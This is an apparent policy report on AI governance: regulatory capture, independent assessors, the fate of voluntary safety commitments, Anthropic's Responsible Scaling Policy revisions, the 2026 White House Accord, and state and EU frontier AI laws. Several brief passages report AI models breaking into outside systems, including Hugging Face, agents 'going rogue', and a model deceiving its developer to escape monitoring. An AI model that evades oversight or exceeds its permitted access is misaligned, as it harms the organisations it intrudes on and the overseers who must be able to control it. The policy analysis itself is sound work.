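In October 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. He blamed the company for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has made the charge more generally. He warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create a "moat" protecting them from competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Ferguson prefers to enforce existing laws, and his agency is investigating several leading AI companies.

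A costly rule can give large labs an advantage over smaller competitors. If a new rule cost every developer $5 million a year, a lab with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025% of it on the rule, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. The large lab might welcome the rule even if it did nothing for safety. But it gains this advantage only if the start-up has to follow the rule, and several of the main AI rules exempt small developers.

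| Rule or proposal | Who has to follow it | Likely burden on small rivals |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, with the heaviest duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Very low |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations | None below the threshold, but high for a young company that trains a very large model |
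| EU AI Act | All providers of general-purpose models for copyright and transparency, but only providers of the most advanced models for severe risks | Moderate |
| GSA's AI clause | Contractors of any size that sell the government certain products built on language models | Potentially high |

Anthropic's public support for SB 53 is hard to explain as an attack on start-ups, but the law could still help the company against rivals of its own size. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because its competitors would then have to pay for the same work. If Anthropic already publishes a safety framework and another frontier lab does not, a law requiring one costs the other lab more. Such a law would not be capture, though, if the framework made the public safer.

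Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees talked about companies using AI policy against competitors. Most were more worried that industry would get weak rules or none. One doubted that labs wanted protection from competitors, since they had not yet found a way to make money. That reason is out of date because the leading labs now earn billions of dollars. Another argued that regulatory costs are a minor barrier when training a model costs a billion dollars, which is still true for companies that want to compete at the frontier.

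Even some opponents of central regulation doubt that labs support it to create barriers for competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the technology industry "remarkably unlikely" to have lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. It warns that other groups threatened by AI, such as lawyers, teachers and media companies, could also capture a regulator. Excluding labs could therefore give these groups more influence over the rules.

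An accusation of capture can itself serve a company's interests. The essay *Reverse regulatory capture* uses that phrase for companies that complain of capture to avoid regulation. Sacks is a technology investor, and many investors would profit from lighter rules. That doesn't make his charge false, just as Anthropic's business interests don't make its safety warnings false. A better test is to compare what a lab says in public with what it asks for in private. Wei and colleagues found that many companies were less supportive of regulation in private. Another useful test is whether a lab supports rules that cost it more than they cost its rivals.

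### Publishing meetings and findings

Published minutes let outsiders see who asked for a change and answer the argument before officials decide. For the EU code, the Commission could have published each company's requests next to the text they affected. Other participants might then have challenged the change on discrimination while the drafters were still working on it.

Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study doubted that disclosure would be enough. Companies can move conversations from recorded meetings to private dinners, and a small charity may have no one to read hundreds of pages of minutes. Disclosure still costs little, and it works best if officials also explain why they accepted or rejected each major request.

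Test findings are harder to publish because some would help attackers. But Trump's June 2026 order on testing frontier models keeps more secret than it needs to. Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. A yearly summary could say how many models the government tested, how many had serious problems and how many of those the developers fixed. That would let Congress ask whether the government was too lenient, without revealing how to attack a model.

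### Rules for staff who move between labs and government

Governments need people from labs, so a ban on hiring them would do more harm than good. If an engineer from OpenAI joins CAISI for a year, the government should pay the engineer's salary, because a lab that pays it can expect something in return. The engineer could help design a test for hacking ability but should not judge OpenAI's models, help set the threshold at which a rule applies to them, or see confidential results from OpenAI's competitors. After leaving, the engineer could return to research at OpenAI but, for a fixed period, should not lobby CAISI.

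Enforcing these limits depends on recognising conflicts of interest, and a researcher told Wei and colleagues that government ethics offices often don't know enough about the AI industry to do so. In the EU, the European Ombudsman examined 15 agencies and found large differences in how they monitor staff who leave for private companies, according to The Good Lobby's *Record high complaints to the European Ombudsman*. She has since issued guidelines that recommend clear rules and regular training.

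### Assessors whom labs don't pay

An assessor who depends on a lab for income has a reason to go easy on it. California's SB 813 rules out payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year may still avoid harsh findings.

In the Federation of American Scientists' October 2026 proposal, Mingyan Liu suggests that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres to check the NSA's standards for testing frontier models. These centres don't depend on the labs' money because their agreements restrict outside work. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that contractors run the centres, which depend on federal support and have long-term relationships with the agencies that sponsor them.

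Such a check could catch mistakes in the government's own tests. Suppose the NSA tests models on 200 hacking tasks and covers any model that completes at least 60% of them. A model completes 110, or 55%, so it isn't covered. A research centre then finds that 30 of the tasks it failed were impossible because the NSA had set them up incorrectly. Without those tasks, the model completed 110 out of 170, or about 65%, so it should be covered. Under Liu's plan, the centre would report the mistake, but government agencies would still make the final decision.

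Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to a model, based on what an organisation does, such as running a power grid. This would make it harder for a lab to reward its best customers with early access, or for officials to reward their friends with it. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that the extra assessment would take time and money but considers this manageable, partly because the centres already have Pentagon contracts.

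Those contracts are also the plan's main weakness. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so a centre that relies on the Pentagon for most of its income might hesitate to say that the NSA was wrong. It might also struggle to treat Anthropic's models fairly while the Pentagon was fighting the company in court. The plan protects the assessment from the labs' money but not from the government's interests. A centre sponsored by another department would be more independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes one for the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, though that centre would also need protection from political pressure.

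Private auditors could add another check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait a set period before moving between audit work and the industry. It also calls for standard contracts, so that a lab can't look for the most lenient auditor, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the labs. A government could, for example, charge every large lab a fee and choose the auditors itself. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain from more auditing, but these safeguards would restrict their organisations too.

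Changing how assessors are paid does not give them better information. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of auditing, and at the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. They think current practice reaches the lowest level at best, and that the two highest are not yet feasible. An assessor who takes no money from a lab can still miss a problem if the lab chooses which records to show, so the right to inspect records and interview staff matters as much as who pays.

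## Do labs and governments keep voluntary bargains?

Labs have mostly kept the voluntary safety promises that required little of them. There is much less evidence that they keep demanding ones, and Anthropic withdrew its best-known promise in February 2026, before having to act on it. The US government hasn't been a dependable partner either. It has left CAISI without a permanent director since July 2026, and CAISI has stopped publishing its findings.

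### Why voluntary promises are fragile

A lab that delays a model to make it safer bears the losses from the delay, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Its competitors can win customers in the meantime. If they have promised to do the same, they gain by quietly breaking that promise.

Some invented figures show the problem. Two labs have each promised not to release a model until its safeguards pass a test. The table gives each lab's profit in millions of dollars.

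| | Lab B keeps its promise | Lab B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A keeps its promise** | A earns 80, B earns 80 | A earns 50, B earns 100 |
| **Lab A breaks its promise** | A earns 100, B earns 50 | A earns 70, B earns 70 |

Each lab earns more when both keep the promise (80) than when both break it (70), because an accident with one lab's model would drive customers away from the other too. But whatever the other lab does, each lab earns 20 more by breaking its promise, so both may break it.

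A penalty can remove the temptation if somebody notices the breach. Let d be the chance that outsiders find out, and P what the lab then loses. A lab that cares only about profit keeps its promise when:

d × P > 20

If the penalty for a discovered breach, P, is 60, outsiders have to discover more than a third of breaches for the lab to be better off keeping its promise. If they discover only one in ten, P has to be more than 200. A voluntary promise usually carries no fine, so P is mostly embarrassment and lost business. The share of breaches discovered, d, is often small as well, because most of the evidence is in the lab's own records.

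Real labs deal with the same governments, customers and staff for years, so a lab may protect its reputation by keeping an expensive promise. This incentive works only if outsiders can tell whether the lab kept its promise.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a lab has kept a voluntary commitment, even when it has done the work it promised. In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, pledged to assess the safety of their models before releasing them. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for frontier risks such as hacking and self-replication but did not publish the evaluations. This may not have broken the pledge, which was to assess models, but it means nobody outside DeepSeek can judge whether the tests were any good or whether the company acted on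 them. Outsiders can at least download DeepSeek's models and run their own tests.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have testers attack their models, to protect the models from theft and to report publicly on what the models can do. The White House did not set up a system to check whether the companies followed through.

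In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to answer that question from public documents. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. A company scored a point for an indicator if something it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently made each of the 480 decisions (30 indicators for each of 16 companies) and agreed about 76% of the time. The whole team discussed the decisions on which they disagreed.

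The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta both scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The results for single indicators varied even more:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Set up or join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
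| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for all the kinds of risk on the White House list | 2 |
| Have a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company reported what its models can do, which is unsurprising because that also helps sell them. Every company also got the point for joining a forum, which was easy because belonging to a consortium run by CAISI was enough. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that members shared non-public information with the government there. OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with governments because they had signed testing agreements. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since signed similar agreements, so a new count would probably be higher.

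Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two-thirds, so the average can't be higher than about 21%.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, since only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Companies also have good reason not to describe their defences to thieves, so some of the low scores for security may reflect secrecy rather than neglect.

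Other scores are probably too generous. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and pictures. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when a company also did something that worked against the same goal, partly because the White House had never defined what "protecting children" required.

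The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments. If so, the White House got companies to promise some things they were already doing.

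### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework of its kind. The policy committed the company to testing its models for dangerous abilities and required stronger safeguards for any model that crossed a set threshold. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to stop. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

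Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had some success. In May 2025 the company introduced stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which it says it could do alone and at reasonable cost. Within months of the policy's publication, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks, and several governments later began to require such frameworks.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

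- **The thresholds were unclear.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.
- **Governments had moved slowly.** Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other labs to act. Washington had instead turned towards competitiveness and growth.
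- **One company might not be able to meet the higher standards.** RAND, for example, had described the top security level in its scheme as "currently not possible".

Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that if a careful developer paused and the others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

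That argument is reasonable, but it also suits a company that wants to keep selling its models. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen. It dropped the pledge because it expected to face an impossible choice, so nobody knows whether it would have paused. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a real pause could have been useful, because it would have credibly shown that Anthropic thought the risks were serious and might have pushed others to act.

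The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund trace an escape clause to the first version, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless developer. The second version went further and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people still thought the pledge was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

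In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi treats that as the main harm. He credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly and in advance, but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on and that this makes future coordination harder, including between labs and governments. Williams and Freund disagree overall. They were unhappy about the change at first but concluded that honesty about a company's limits is better than a promise it won't keep. They also thought the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced a pause.

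The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic probably didn't cause the change, although the timing also raised that suspicion. Both came on the same day, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported them together. But Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal under the new policy dated 19 February, five days before the ultimatum, and the Pentagon was objecting to Anthropic's limits on military use, not to this policy.

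### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic still promises to delay a very powerful model if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors can make such a case and it can't match them. It has made no promise to wait in the situation that worries it most, when a rival with weak safeguards is close behind.

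In place of the old pledge, Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. The goals are not binding, and the company grades its own progress. The risk reports need review by outside experts only in limited circumstances. Williams and Freund say Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework", but they welcome the reports for also covering some models the company uses only internally. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

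Anthropic says it has met some of the new goals. It launched its planned security research projects by April. It had also set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to match the combined ability of all the outsiders in its reward programme to find ways around its chemical and biological safeguards. It reported meeting that goal on 6 October 2026. This was real work, but it did not require Anthropic to hold back a product while a competitor released one.

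The policy keeps changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for models that automate AI research and for those that could help develop new biological or chemical weapons. The new thresholds may measure danger better, or they may be easier to stay below. An outsider would have to apply the old and new thresholds to the same model to find out.

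In November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy shortly before its planned IPO, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short AI-written summary. So the policy still has some effect, though it no longer contains the old promise.

If labs can't keep expensive promises on their own, they should want rules that also bind their competitors. Williams and Freund thought in the spring that Anthropic was doing less to get such rules than its own argument required. It has since done more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and listed voluntary steps the company had already taken towards them.

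### Has the government kept its side?

A lab that lets officials examine an unreleased model needs them to be competent and fair, and the public needs them to report what they find. CAISI has had trouble meeting each of these needs.

If each specialist cost $400,000 a year in pay, computing power and overheads, CAISI's $10 million budget would pay for 25 specialists. UK AISI's budget is about eight times as large and would pay for about 200. CAISI has agreements with at least five large companies, so it has to choose what to leave out.

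CAISI has also lacked steady leadership since Collin Burns lost the top job in April. When his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, a Commerce Department official told Axios that the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only on 30 June, took over as CAISI's acting director while still running NIST. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by 8 November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

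By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely some AI systems performed. The need to keep unfixed flaws secret doesn't explain the halt, because CAISI had been able to publish some findings before. The halt also weakens voluntary promises. It lowers d, the chance of discovering a breach, because outsiders have no new CAISI findings to compare with what labs tell them.

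Critics fear that the informal line from CAISI's staff to a White House office could let political staff change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the centre. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, to the detriment of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

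Supporters of the arrangement hope it will give the centre influence and money. They may be right, because the White House can bring in departments with legal powers. A warning about a dangerous model is of little use if it stays in a small office that senior officials ignore.

Which view is right depends largely on whether White House staff can change a finding or only read it. CAISI could protect itself by recording its conclusions before it sends them to the White House and keeping the original for Congress to inspect. It is less likely to have this protection under an informal arrangement, because no written rule limits what the White House may ask for. Findings about any lab could be distorted, since officials might play down a flaw in an American model because they want to beat China, or exaggerate one because they dislike the lab that made it.

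### The White House Accord

The best current test of whether voluntary promises work is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the six:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
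- Greg Brockman of OpenAI
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia
- Elon Musk of xAI
- Sundar Pichai of Google
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, went to the meeting but did not sign. Both companies had joined the 2023 commitments and were among the six highest scorers.

The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. They should also stop models from breaking into computer systems.
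2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

These layers could be useful together. If a lab's engineers ignored a warning because they were rushing to launch a model, the auditor could take it to directors with the power to delay the launch, but only if the lab had shown the auditor the warning.

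The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text leaves open turning its measures into law "over time". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. The administration has not said how it will monitor the companies, and the Associated Press reports that labs can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. Existing law may still provide a little pressure, because a company that falsely told customers or investors that an auditor had approved its controls could face a deception claim.

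The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. These meetings could help keep rivals from undercutting each other, because each lab would know what the others had promised. But they also carry antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement between companies to slow AI development.

### The dates agreed on 3 December

Members of Trump's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December 2026. CNA carried the White House's account of what they agreed:

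- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team and hire an external auditor.
- By the same day, each company will announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same day, each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review whether it is complying with the accord.

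These dates are a clear improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had no deadlines. None of the new deadlines had passed by early December, so it was too soon to say whether the companies would meet them.

Some of the promises are firmer than others. A company could meet part of the December deadline by announcing a process, even if the controls did not yet exist. The board meeting is only an aim. The order of the dates is also awkward, because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they will presumably use. The board committees may then have to judge compliance with standards that are only a few days old. Their first reviews will probably show more about whether the companies have set up the right teams than about whether their models are safe.

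Trump announced the task force on 4 October and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which would make the report due around 1 February 2027. One of its leaders is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, so the task force would look fairer if it published the evidence it used to judge each company.

### How to tell whether the companies kept the accord

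Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did about each part of it. For the accord, that report would be due by 29 March 2027 and would need to contain more than a statement of compliance.

| Layer | What an outsider would need to see |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | The minimum standards, the models they cover, and how many incidents the controls caught or missed |
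| Internal team | Who leads it, how many people it has, and whether it can hold back a model |
| External auditor | Its name, who pays it, which records and unreleased models it can examine, and a summary of its findings |
| Board committee | Its members and their ties to the company, when it met, and which problems it told the company to fix |

Some necessary evidence does not belong to any one layer:

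- **What the company did before.** Many labs already had safety teams. A company that renames an existing team has met the deadline but changed nothing.
- **Every version of the standards.** A company could otherwise keep its promise by quietly making it easier.
- **Incidents that outsiders discovered.** If a victim reports that an AI agent broke into its systems and the lab's own records don't mention it, the controls failed.
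- **What the government does about a missed deadline.** Someone in the administration has to receive the evidence, and the public should know who it is.

The companies could keep some details secret. For example, an auditor can report that it found three serious weaknesses and that the company has fixed two, without publishing a method for getting around a safeguard.

An outsider could then score the six companies on all four layers, marking each result as kept, broken or unknown. Including "unknown" would avoid a weakness of the 2025 study, which gave a company that hid its work the same zero as one that had done none. If all six companies named their auditors by 31 December but none revealed what the auditors could examine, they would have kept the promise to hire an auditor, while whether the auditors could do their job would still be unknown.

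## When should taking part be required by law?

Companies that signed the White House accord can't be fined for missing a deadline, but a law can attach a penalty to the same kind of promise. The European Union and three American states now have laws that penalize frontier labs for failing to do some of what they used to do voluntarily, though none of the state laws requires labs to let government testers examine a model before its release.

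The case for compulsion is strongest for documents, audits and incident reports. It is weaker for pre-release testing, because a government needs skilled staff to use the access. It is weakest for joint research, which goes badly if one side takes part unwillingly.

### The case for a mandate

A voluntary programme tends to attract the labs that object to it least. Meta could refuse to sign the EU's code of practice, but it can't opt out of the AI Act if it wants to offer its models in Europe. California's legislators also had the less willing labs in mind when they wrote in the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that the major developers had already made published safety frameworks a best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

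A mandate also treats competitors alike. The office of Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said the bill turned the companies' voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field". A lab that spends a month on extra tests has less reason to worry about falling behind if its rivals must do the same.

The third argument, drawn from the quarrels of 2026, is that a lab's duties under a law don't depend on whether officials like its chief executive. If Congress required CAISI to test every model above some threshold, a lab couldn't withdraw from testing because it was angry with the Pentagon, and the White House couldn't exclude it. This protection is limited because people still have to enforce the law. Under each of the three state laws, only the attorney general can sue, and in all three states that is an elected politician. Congress could also pre-empt the state laws.

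### The case against

Legislators may write a test into law just before it stops being useful. Once Anthropic's models could pass most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, the results were of little use in judging the real danger, but a law requiring those tests would still have required them.

The thresholds in these laws could go out of date in the same way. All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that such a measure is attractive because developers can estimate computing power before training, whereas officials often learn what a model can do only afterwards. He assumes that progress will keep coming from larger training runs, and accepts that major improvements in algorithms would weaken his argument. Bommasani and colleagues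 therefore want governments to be able to replace the measure, not just raise the number.

A mandate can also reward labs for doing the minimum. Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine it for not following it. This exposes a lab to fines only for commitments it has made, so a cautious lawyer will advise it to promise less. A lab can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a law of this kind would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

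Audits have a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues support them but warn that they could become a "checkbox exercise", and that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. A yearly audit could also miss several models. The researchers propose that findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold, and that major releases and serious incidents trigger new reviews.

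The agency also needs enough expertise to judge the models. If it doesn't understand a model, it can delay a harmless one or, worse, approve a dangerous one and falsely reassure the public. Illinois chose its emergency management agency, which can charge large developers for its costs but will depend on private auditors for much of the technical work. New York has planned for more expertise of its own. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has launched a centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help review the labs' frameworks. Where governments rely on private auditors, Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an incompetent firm's accreditation.

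The objections about weak tests and minimum compliance apply more to detailed laws than to mandatory participation. A legislature could require labs to submit to testing and let an agency choose and update the tests. But the last objection then becomes more serious, because the agency must be competent enough to choose them.

### What current laws compel

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models put on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply. The American laws take effect at different times.

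| Law | Main dates | What it requires of a large lab | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Document its models; for the most advanced ones, also test them, reduce severe risks and secure them | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
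| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Much the same, and register with the state | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Registration from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Much the same, and pay for an independent audit every year | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

California, New York and Illinois share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Each defines a "large" developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's, and the amendment lowered its maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York's attorney general has since announced a dedicated AI enforcement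 unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

The state fines are tiny for a frontier lab. A lab with $20 billion in annual revenue might gain $20 million by skipping a safety step. A state fine of $1 million, or even $3 million, wouldn't outweigh that gain even if the state caught the lab every time. The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, which would outweigh the gain if the chance of getting caught were more than one in thirty. Regulators may not impose the maximum, and a state could sue over several violations at once. A public lawsuit would also embarrass the company. But on money alone, only the European law is likely to change such a lab's decision.

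The European powers go further in other ways. The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, which it or its experts can then evaluate, and it can fine a company that refuses. It can also make a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can use these powers to check compliance or investigate severe risks, but the Act makes developers responsible for testing and does not require a government test of every new model before release.

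Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles auditors to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, though the lab can make them read the material on its premises and restrict note-taking. Neither the auditor nor the lab may have a financial interest in the other. The audit checks whether the lab has complied with the law and with its own framework, so a lab with an unambitious framework could still get a favorable report. The lab has to publish the report within 30 days but may redact it, and the copy it sends to the state is redacted too.

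The definition of an incident is also narrow. In California and Illinois, a theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, the deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models injured nobody, so it may well have fallen outside both states' definitions. Harm from the federal government's lawful activity doesn't count as a catastrophic risk either, which leaves most military use for Washington to regulate.

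### Who wants mandatory rules?

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought preventing a catastrophe might be only part of its motive. One of the company's proposals would fill the gap in the incident rules. If a lab's model broke into another organisation's systems during development or testing and read, changed or destroyed protected material, the lab would have to notify that organisation promptly in writing.

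On 9 September OpenAI called for national rules. Writing for the company, Lehane (2026) argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI systems which speed up AI research need "more than voluntary commitments". Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) linked the call to incidents in which the company's own agents had gone rogue. Lehane asked for common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and clear incident reporting, but only for the few labs with the most capable systems. He wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. Until then, states could pass similar laws that Congress might later adopt, an approach he called "reverse federalism".

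The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* expressed scepticism about OpenAI's proposal because a well-resourced frontier lab already does everything on its list. That is a fair reason to doubt that the rules would change OpenAI much, but not to reject them, since they can still bind labs that don't already follow them. Congress would need to require more if it also wanted to raise the leading labs' standards.

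The Trump administration prefers that the companies police themselves, as its June order and the September accord show. It has also opposed state laws on AI developers, but Illinois passed one anyway (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The administration's best argument is that fixed rules would slow American labs while Chinese labs carried on. This argument is stronger against a long approval process than against a duty to report a break-in within three days.

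Britain also relies on voluntary access. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, but UK AISI still has no legal right to see an unreleased model. Such a right might not have helped UK AISI with Mythos 5.1, because Britain couldn't have threatened to ban a model that wasn't on sale there. A legal requirement is strongest in a country where the lab is based or has many customers.

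### What a law obtains poorly

Courts can enforce a duty when they can tell whether a lab has performed it, as with a duty to file an incident report within 72 hours or to let an auditor see its records. These duties also make voluntary promises easier to check, because they create evidence that outsiders can compare with what the lab said.

A law could have made OpenAI hand over the models that UK AISI tested in 2025, but it's hard to write a law that requires early candour, such as an engineer telling testers which part the lab is worried about so they can start there. An unwilling lab can answer every question accurately and volunteer nothing, or send a lawyer to a meeting when the testers need the person who built the filter.

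Requiring labs to take part may make them more guarded. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but a nervous company may still say less. Officials can reduce this effect by separating the people who test models from the people who impose fines.

Laws can get some candour from individual employees. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something wrong may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Both states also require large labs to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and in Illinois the lab must give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation.

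Joint research is the hardest form of participation to compel, because a government can order a lab to supply computing power or staff hours but not good ideas about how to measure a model's hacking ability. The government will usually do better by offering something in return, such as classified knowledge, a safe harbour or faster tests.

This suggests that legislation can start by requiring documents, incident reports and audits, which demand relatively little of the government. It should require access to models before release once an agency can test them quickly and keep them secure. Waiting until a lab refuses access would be risky, because the agency would then have to hire testers in the middle of a dispute.

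### The enforcement pyramid

A regulator with the power to compel companies to take part can try persuasion first. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that punishing every mistake loses the goodwill of companies that are trying to comply, and that relying only on persuasion lets other companies exploit the regulator. They recommended starting with persuasion, escalating if it fails, and easing off when the company cooperates.

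They drew this as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base because most cases should end there. Warnings, fines and criminal penalties come above it, and suspension or revocation of the company's licence is at the top. The company responds to persuasion because it knows the regulator can take away its licence.

Imagine a law that gives a regulator 30 days with every covered model before its release. A lab refuses. The regulator could respond in these steps:

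1. Officials ask for the reason. If the lab is afraid of leaks, they offer to test the model on its own premises.
2. If the lab still refuses, the regulator writes to its board, cites the law and gives it five working days to comply or object. The letter also bars release for 14 days.
3. The regulator orders the lab to produce its own test results and sends in an independent auditor at the lab's expense.
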